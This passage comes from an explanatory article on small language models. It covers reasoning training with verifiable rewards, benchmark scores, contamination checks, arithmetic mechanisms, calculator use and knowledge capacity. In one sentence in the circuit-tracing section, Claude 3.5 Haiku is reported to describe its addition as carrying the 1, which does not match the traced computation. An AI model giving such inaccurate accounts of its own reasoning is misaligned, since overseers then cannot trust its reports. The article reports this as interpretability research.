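One remedy is to mix one part long traces with four parts short ones. This raised the 3B Qwen model's average to 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone. The 3B Llama model gained less, reaching 35.1 with mixed traces. The Qwen model's answers averaged about 1,250 tokens after training on mixed traces, compared with 3,385 after long traces and 576 after short ones.

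The study covers only mathematics and a modest amount of training data. It shows that a few thousand long reasoning traces are a poor way to teach a very small model, but such a model could still learn to use long traces through other training.

### How verifiable rewards train reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need a teacher's solutions, only problems whose answers a program can check. One round of training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, goes as follows:

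1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known solution. In the version described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model puts its answer in a marked box, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests instead.
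3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.
5. The updated model writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, so training strongly raises the probability of a rare success.

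Unlike training on chat preference pairs, this procedure bases the reward on whether the answer is right, so a confident tone or a neat layout does not increase it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast between training for responses that people prefer and training on signals such as correctness, passed tests and valid proofs. The procedure also uses attempts from the current model, so training addresses the errors the model makes now. If right answers became less likely, as can happen under DPO, the next group of attempts would show the drop.

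Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't require anyone to specify what good reasoning looks like. If going back to check a step leads to more right answers, training makes checking more common, and the trace can grow up to the token limit. For a small model, this has an advantage over distillation because the model learns only from traces it was able to write.

The reward still depends on the final answer, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one, and training reinforces all of its steps, including the errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

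A more serious limit for small models appears when every attempt in a group fails. All the rewards are then 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the problem then contributes nothing to training. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group 92% of the time. A model therefore learns most from problems it already solves occasionally, and a weaker model can occasionally solve fewer of the hard ones.

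### Reasoning scores of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5

Recent small models score far better on reasoning than those of 2023. Google DeepMind reports results for the Gemma 4 family, which can write a reasoning trace before answering, and for Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation. The benchmarks include LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
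|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 37.5 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.5 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.5 | 78.8 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.2 | 84.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, without thinking | 20.8 | 42.4 | 29.1 |

E2B, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, beat the older 27B model on all three tests. Size still matters a great deal within the new generation. On AIME, the 12B model scored 35 points higher than E4B, and the 31B model scored another 12 points higher. The five-point gap between E2B and E4B is only one and a half problems.

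The 26B-A4B model is a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, but it uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. It therefore does roughly as much computation per token as E4B, yet its AIME score is more than twice as high. The two designs differ in other ways, but the result suggests that total parameters matter more here than computation per token. Because all the parameters have to be stored, such a model isn't small in the sense used here. Neither is Alibaba's newest open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

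Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, from early 2026, includes small reasoning models. On the model card for the 9B version, the company's Qwen team compares its 9B and 4B models with larger ones. The card has no AIME score but gives scores for two rounds of HMMT, a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest for secondary-school students. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of open-weight models.

| Model | HMMT Feb. 2025 | HMMT Nov. 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
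|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 74.0 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.2 | 82.9 | 81.7 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking | 63.1 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.7 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.1 | 82.7 |

The 4B model outscored Alibaba's earlier 30B reasoning model on both contests and on GPQA, though not on programming. Developers' own figures warrant some caution, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, got similar results on one test, MMMU-Pro, which consists of questions about images. It measured 69% for the 9B model and 65% for the 4B model, while Qwen reports 70.1% and 66.3%.

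A small model uses little computation per token, but it may need many tokens to reach these scores. Qwen recommends allowing up to 32,768 tokens for most queries and 81,920 for hard contest problems.

The progress between generations also cannot be credited to verifiable rewards alone. Gemma 4 differs from Gemma 3 in architecture as well as training, and the comparison above is between models with thinking on and one that Google DeepMind's model card labels "no think". Qwen lists a new architecture, joint training on text and images, and larger-scale reinforcement learning among the changes in Qwen3.5. The comparison of sizes within Gemma 4 has fewer confounding differences, although the designs still vary somewhat.

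### Memorized answers and fresh problems

A model can also score high because it saw the questions during training. Benchmark problems circulate on the web, often with their solutions, and can end up in the pre-training data. The two main ways to check for this are to change the names, numbers or wording of an old problem and see whether the model still solves it, and to test the model on problems written after its training data was collected.

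The 12B Gemma 4 model can't have scored 77.5% on the 2026 AIME by reciting solutions from its pre-training data, because Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for that data and the contest took place about a year later. However, the cutoff doesn't cover later stages of training, and a new contest problem may resemble an old one.

The evidence for Qwen3.5 is weaker. If the models had memorized the February 2025 contest, their scores should drop sharply on the November one, but the 4B model's score rose by about three points and the 9B model's barely changed. Three of the four larger models on Qwen's card, including GPT-OSS 20B, scored 5 to 11 points higher in November, which suggests that the later contest was easier. The 9B model did not match that gain, but each contest has only about 30 problems, so one problem is worth roughly three points and the shortfall could be chance.

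Older benchmarks are the most likely to have appeared in training data. The GSM8K and MATH problems have been public since 2021, which is a reason to give more weight to recent contests when judging what a small model can solve without having memorized the answer.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may already have been able to solve the additional problems occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k. The model makes $k$ attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large $k$ approximates the range of problems the model can solve at all.

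Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. Their mathematics models ranged from 7B to 32B. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

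They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach but narrows the range of solutions it tries. A further test supported this by showing that the base models already had a reasonable probability of writing the trained models' solutions. Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could extend what a student model was able to solve.

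A model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. At least one solution was correctly reasoned for 24 of 25 such problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. Memorization is harder to rule out, because GSM8K and MATH were public years before these base models appeared, and one success in 256 attempts could be a partly memorized solution.

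The results may also reflect limited training more than the method itself, because many of the mathematics models in the study had trained only on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Cai and colleagues cite contrary evidence, including studies that found gains when the reasoning was judged as well as the answer, and one in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

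Their own experiments in 2026 offer something to both camps. They trained five models of 7B to 8B and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. They then tried a curriculum with three steps:

- Find the edge of the model's ability by sampling up to 256 attempts at each problem.
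- Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, half of them solved only after many attempts and half not solved at all.
- Apply reinforcement learning to problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than at the start. Because the improvement depended on a teacher, it shows that a little outside help can let a model learn from problems it previously learned nothing from, but not that reinforcement learning finds new methods by itself. Only one of the five starting models was a base model. The other four were already chat or reasoning models, so their earlier training may have produced some of the easier gains.

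On balance, the evidence suggests that standard training runs mostly draw out what a model of this size can already do, and that longer training or a teacher model can sometimes add to it. This distinction matters less to users than it may seem, because they normally get one answer and have no answer key for picking the right one out of 256. They benefit when a model reliably solves a problem that it previously solved only occasionally.

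### When more thinking does not help

If training and longer traces mainly help a model reach solutions already within its range, they should help little when it lacks a necessary piece of knowledge. Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea tested this in September 2026 on five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B and three Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and 12B). They used problems from recent mathematics contests and from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed.

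The researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning and had it continue several times from the same point. They estimated its chances of success from there by counting how many continuations reached the right answer. If at least one did, they classed the point as an execution bottleneck, meaning the model could find the solution but didn't do so reliably. If none did, they classed it as a knowledge bottleneck.

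They then took traces that had ended in wrong answers and inserted one of three kinds of text partway through:

- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check";
- a short hint written by a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with relevant information but not the answer;
- a hint written for an unrelated problem.

At knowledge bottlenecks, a relevant hint raised the success rate far more than a prompt to reconsider, which helped modestly. An unrelated hint did little, so the benefit came from the hint's content rather than the interruption. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if the model is often missing a fact.

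The labels are approximate. A model with a 5% chance of success from some point will still fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so some of the "knowledge" cases may be solutions that the model rarely finds. A hint from a strong model can suggest a method as well as supply a fact. The experiment does show that outside information often leads a trace to a correct answer when more thinking doesn't.

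Small models reached knowledge bottlenecks more often than larger ones and made worse use of the hints. The benefit from hints generally grew with model size, although the least knowledgeable models might have been expected to gain the most.

The researchers then trained a 4B model, FlyBy, to query a larger model for help partway through its reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, using traces in which one query had turned a failure into a success. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with a deduction for cost, so that FlyBy would query the larger model only when it was worthwhile. The larger model received only FlyBy's question, not the problem itself, which kept FlyBy from handing over the whole task.

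The test set had 1,158 problems that the original Qwen3-4B solved at most a quarter of the time. The table shows the percentage solved within eight attempts, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning, no outside help | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with access to the larger model but no training in using it | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to search for documents | 25.8 |
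| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 |
| FlyBy-4B | 46.0 |
| FlyBy-8B | 51.8 |

The test uses problems that Qwen3-4B usually failed, so that model looks worse than it would on an ordinary test, but the comparison among its variants is still informative. More reinforcement learning without outside help barely raised the score, and access to help raised it little until the model had been trained to request it. FlyBy-4B outscored a model more than three times its size and cost 2.7 times less, including the fees for the larger models it called. Its score rose from 25 to 71 on chemistry questions and from 8 to 22 on research mathematics problems. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, without help, solved only 18% of the mathematics problems.

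## Arithmetic in small models

Arithmetic here means exact calculation, in which every digit has to be right. Suppose a question asks how many people a theatre with 62 rows of 79 seats can seat. The answer is 62 × 79 = 4,898. A model that multiplies but answers 4,858 has set up the problem correctly and miscalculated, while one that answers 141 has misunderstood the question and added the two numbers, though it added them correctly.

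In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them up to 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training with GRPO, it added them correctly. Researchers who want to measure arithmetic alone usually give the model a bare calculation, because word problems also test understanding and planning, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out.

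### Tokens and place value

Gemma 4, Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). GPT-style tokenizers cut long numbers from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 678 stays whole. To add these numbers, the model has to line up 678 with 345, whose digits are split across two tokens. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which cutting from the right, or into single digits, improved arithmetic.

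Even large models make arithmetic mistakes that reflect how their tokenizers split numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had frontier models add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. When models misaligned the two numbers, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to shift one of them by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one.

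Single-digit tokens make it easier to match columns, but the model still has to work out place value. When it reads 4768 from left to right, the 4 could stand for tens or millions until the number ends. Separating the digits in the prompt doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) put a bar between the digits in prompts to the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on addition was 56%, compared with 86% on a separate set of problems in normal notation, perhaps because numbers written with bars were rare in the model's training data.

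### Layers and written steps

A model computes each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Gemma 4 E2B has 35 layers, Qwen3-4B has 36 and Gemma 4 E4B has 42. The model uses the same number of layers for a comma as for the first digit of a product, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before writing a digit.

Longer numbers reach that limit quickly. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and two five-digit numbers take 25, before any addition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models tested, which included very large ones, solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even frontier models could not do five-digit multiplication this way. Written steps help because each token the model writes gets its own pass through the layers, and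 later tokens can use the results already written.

### Carries and the leading digit

People add from right to left because carries move left. A model normally writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit before writing any of the columns that determine it. In 4,768 + 5,236 = 10,004, for example, the leading digit depends on a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through every other column.

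| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 + 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In 4,768 + 5,236 = 10,004, the tens, hundreds and thousands digits each add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through every column and becomes the leading 1. If the second number were 5,231, the answer would be 9,999, which has no digit in common with 10,004. A model that answers immediately therefore has to account for the units before it writes the first digit. Working from the right takes five short written steps, four for the column sums and one to put the final carry in front. No step involves more than two digits and a carry.

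Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied how far ahead models look when they add three-digit numbers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B as the models were about to write the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, but identified the units digit less than 24% of the time. The researchers concluded that these models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so a carry is certain. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units digits and the model has to guess. Errors in the leading digit were concentrated in problems of this second kind.

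The researchers calculated that a model that looks one column ahead and otherwise guesses would get the leading digit right 97.4% of the time. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. The model has to guess when the digits sum to 9, which is the most common sum and occurs for one pair in ten, so its expected accuracy is 95%. Three of the four measured scores are higher than that, so the models may get a little information from columns further right.

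*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Qwen3-4B estimates carries on a continuous scale when adding three ten-digit numbers. The carry into a column is the sum of everything to its right, divided by the column's place value and rounded down. Before rounding, the value for the ten-thousands column is 1.0004 in 4,768 + 5,236 and 0.9999 in 4,768 + 5,231, so a small error in estimating it can change the carry. Qwen3-4B's wrong digits were often off by one and clustered where this value was close to a whole number. Probes could often read the right digit from the activations even when the model wrote a wrong one, and the researchers used such readings to correct errors as the model wrote its answer.

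This account suggests that carries that are hard to determine cause more errors than long chains of carries. Dalton's results are consistent with this. The three versions of Olmo-3-7B tested scored 97% to 100% on problems with a carry through every column, but only 66% to 74% on problems with digits that misleadingly suggested carries. Some of the long chains were probably easy because they were familiar, since one of them, 9999 + 1, appears in the model's published training data.

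Writing the answer from right to left should make addition easier, but asking for it in the prompt doesn't work. Olmo-3-7B's accuracy fell from 86% to 57% when Dalton asked for reversed answers. A model would need training on the reversed format to benefit from it.

### What researchers found inside models that add

Researchers can test which parts of a model do the adding by changing its activations during a calculation and observing the effect on the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) did this in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6B), replacing one component's activation at a time with its activation from a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, the most important components retained 96% of the model's preference for the right answer when the researchers replaced all other activations with averages. Only about 1.5% of neurons in the middle and late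 layers were needed.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to even numbers. Each rule slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit it, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest probability because many rules favor it. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns they could recognize, so the model's own categories may differ. The 70B model showed the same mechanism, so it isn't limited to small models.

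Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Moving 9 positions forward from 6 gives 5, the last digit of their sum, 95.

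To test this description, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with ones calculated from the circles and the size. The replacements had up to 86% of the effect of the real activations. The researchers also fitted formulas of this kind to about 4,600 important neurons, and the formulas gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance. They could not isolate how the model combines two numbers into a sum. The description also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, even though that model was the most accurate of the three.

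Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds a more readable replacement for parts of a model and traces the steps of a calculation through it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. In a related test, researchers replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the model's prediction of a year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The tracing covers individual examples and does not measure what share of the model's addition it explains overall. When asked how it had found 95, the model described carrying the 1, which did not match the traced calculation.

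These three accounts are largely compatible. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 contributes to an approximate result, while a circle of 10 gives the exact last digit. However, the two studies of open models used numbers that fit into a single token, so the models wrote each answer in one step. Longer sums are less well understood. Dalton could read carries from Olmo-3-7B's activations using probes, but swapping activations between problems with opposite carries never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. Another method of changing the carry worked in at most 12.5% of cases.

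### Accuracy by length and size

Dalton also tested Olmo-3-7B after each stage of its chat training. The table shows percent accuracy on addition. The figures by length combine answers with and without written steps and weight carry patterns equally.

| Latest training stage | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | No steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97 | 78 | 64 | 79.1 | 84.1 |
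| DPO | 98 | 75 | 55 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| Verifiable rewards | 100 | 82 | 70 | 86.9 | 93.1 |

The last two columns include only problems for which the model finished both answers, and this set differs between rows. On the 290 problems that the first and final versions both finished, they scored almost the same without written steps, 86.6% and 86.9%. With steps, the first version scored 89.0% and the final version 93.1%. The difference between these gains could be due to chance, but another test also suggests that the final version writes more useful steps. When Dalton gave all three versions the same written steps, they did best with steps from the final version.

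The final version also often failed to stop, finishing both answers within 2,048 tokens on only 63 of 128 six-digit problems, so its 93.1% leaves out many failures. Small models can also be much better at one operation than another. Qwen3-8B scored almost 100% on addition but about 57% on subtraction in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025).

Multiplication without written steps is harder still. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 problems, from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit.

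| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 50.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 |

The smallest model had the highest score, so at this scale the model family matters more than the parameter count. Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit pairs right, 2.6% of three-digit pairs and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit problems. Qwen3.5 2B got 26.5% of three-digit pairs right, far below the 90% that most of the larger models reached in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*.

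Wrong answers were often close to the correct ones. Qwen3.5 2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and 93% of its wrong tens digits were still correctly odd or even, about twice the share expected by chance. This would fit a model that tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than its exact value, but the Gemma and Llama models showed no such effect.

Writing out steps helps large models too. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models on calculations to 15 significant digits. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3 235B's score from 64.4% to 92.0% on addition and from 18.2% to 64.2% on multiplication. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) trained a model with fewer than 100 million parameters on a particular method of calculation. The model scored above 80% on basic arithmetic problems outside its training examples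 and outscored several larger general models. A small model can therefore learn arithmetic procedures if its training concentrates on them, but long calculations remain a problem. Bie and colleagues found that in frontier models, each borderline carry in a long sum fails more or less independently, so the chance of a wrong answer grows with the number of such carries.

### Calculators and code

A calculator avoids these problems. The model writes an expression in an agreed format, and a program evaluates it and inserts the result into the text for the model to use. With code execution, the model writes a short program instead. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large closed model, stayed close to 100% accuracy on long additions when it could run code. It still made errors when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

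Small models often misjudge when to use a calculator. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared models' decisions with whether they could solve each problem unaided. Depending on the model, 26.5% to 54.0% of decisions on arithmetic questions were wrong. Most of Qwen3-8B's errors were unnecessary calls, which it made on 38.2% of questions. These calls waste time but do less harm than skipping a needed one.

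Whether a model calls a calculator can also depend on the wording of its instructions. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma 3 model never called the calculator under a prompt written for Qwen3 models, but called it for 12.2% of problems under a different prompt. A developer can take the decision away from the model by having the program send every calculation to the calculator, as long as the program can recognize which requests involve arithmetic.

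Passing the right expression to a calculator is harder to automate, because the model still has to work out the right steps. If it enters 62 + 79, the calculator will return 141 even if the theatre problem needs a different calculation. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested calculator use on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers. The calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model, but some right answers became wrong, particularly with the Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama 3.2 models.

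Larger models are also better at using tools over several steps. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 on Tau2, in which a model calls tools to handle simulated customer-service requests. On the retail tasks, E2B scored 34.6, E4B 67.1 and the 12B model 77.6. These tasks demand much more of a model than calling a calculator does, since it has to choose among tools and track what each one returns.

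## Factual accuracy and the storage capacity of weights

Factual recall means using the weights alone, without documents or search, to answer questions such as what year a particular university opened. Unlike the product of any two numbers, which a calculator can work out for a small model using one procedure, these answers can't be computed.

A model can learn a skill as a rule that also covers cases absent from its training data. But its weights have to store arbitrary facts separately, because these facts can't be worked out from one another. For example, the founding years of a thousand universities don't reveal the founding year of another.

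Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calculates how much information a model needs to store a fact. If a university could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 candidates, so identifying the right one takes about 9 bits, or nine yes-or-no choices, since $2^9$ is 512. A model can store a little less if it guesses well, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found that models could partly predict unseen facts of some types. But the weights must store whatever the model can't predict, and longer reasoning won't supply it.

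### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model's weights can hold by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and a work location determined by the employer. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, one person's attributes take about 47 bits to specify. The researchers used how well a model predicted the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored, then divided that by its parameter count.

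Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth or width, once training had shown each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly four million of the people described in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li count these facts as knowledge rather than memorized sentences because models trained this way can answer questions about them, such as when a person was born.

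*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization using strings of random tokens, which contain no facts. No part of such a string helps to predict the rest, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits are needed to encode the string using the model, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorized. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity. The models had about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, so any figure for a 7B model is an extrapolation.

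One of the two estimates is for exact strings, and the other is for facts that appeared in the training data in varied wordings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and its own small models, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. This figure therefore depends on the data and the training. In all these experiments, capacity grows in proportion to the parameter count, and Lu and colleagues found the same with facts about real companies.

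### Why a 7B model still misses facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words, and believe that these carry fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a model that fits on a laptop could store all the knowledge in both, though real 7B models obviously don't.

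One reason is that models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100 exposures. Lu and colleagues trained models on facts about companies and found that they memorized almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes over the data, and that capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes. A small model easily learns the name of the US capital, which may appear a million times in a single pass over a large web crawl, but it is less likely to learn the opening year of a provincial museum, which may appear five times.

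Most training text also contains little worth remembering. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless biographies and each useful fact appeared 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3, so rare facts were again affected most. Starting every useful passage with a special token, as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. The models learned on their own to favor marked text when storing knowledge.

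A model stores facts in the same weights that hold its other abilities. Li divides the parameters into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and those for language itself. This division is conceptual, since nobody has shown where the boundaries lie in a real model. Later training can also overwrite stored facts. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one type of fact and then on another, it lost many of the earlier facts. A model can relearn a common fact because it will soon reappear in the training data, but a rare fact may not.

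Models also store some facts wastefully. Lu and colleagues found that learning both who runs a company and which company a person runs took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, which a model could calculate by subtraction. Only closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and the code for that type, took less capacity than unrelated facts.

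There are many more facts than Wikipedia's articles and textbooks suggest. Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, has about 15 billion entries of the form "this thing has this property with this value". Extrapolating from models of up to 0.5B parameters, Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing all of them in 100 passes would take about 1,000 billion parameters. By the same extrapolation, a 12B model would hold a little over 1% of them. The extrapolation is long, and it implies 67 parameters per fact, far more than a founding year should need at 2 bits per parameter. Still, it shows a large gap between what a model could store under ideal conditions and what it stores after training with few repetitions.

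### What quantization does to knowledge

Rounding the weights could further reduce how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models to eight bits and found no loss of capacity, even in models that were already storing as much as they could. At four bits, capacity dropped from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. This drop looks serious because many people run small models at four bits.

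Lowering a model's precision had almost no effect in a test on a working system. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs Gemma 4 E4B on an Android device. Ren compared versions of the model at different precisions on 312 clinical cases from Kenya, without giving it any documents to consult. The four-bit version's answers contained 32.8% of the key facts that experts had listed, compared with 32.0% for the 16-bit version. On a second benchmark, the 16-bit version did slightly better.

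The two results are compatible. Allen-Zhu and Li had packed their models with random facts, so rounding had no spare capacity to remove. Standard clinical advice probably appears so often in a general-purpose model's training data that it survives some rounding. Rare facts would be lost first, and a test of first-line treatment would barely detect the loss. The two studies also used different rounding methods. A parameter stored in two bits, as some are in the smallest version of E4B, still can't hold more than two bits of information.

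### Knowledge and size across 93 models

Li (2026) tested how much real models know at each size, which laboratory estimates of capacity don't show. The test has 1,400 questions on facts such as the founding years of journals and bridges, or the research field of a particular computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in the second tier, for example, if Qwen2.5 7B got it right and the 0.5B model didn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that all six got wrong.

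Li ran the test on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.910), and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters should therefore add seven or eight points.

Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. According to the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results are consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points a year, but not with the 15 expected under the law. The trend was also flat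 on SimpleQA, another test of facts, while scores on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size.

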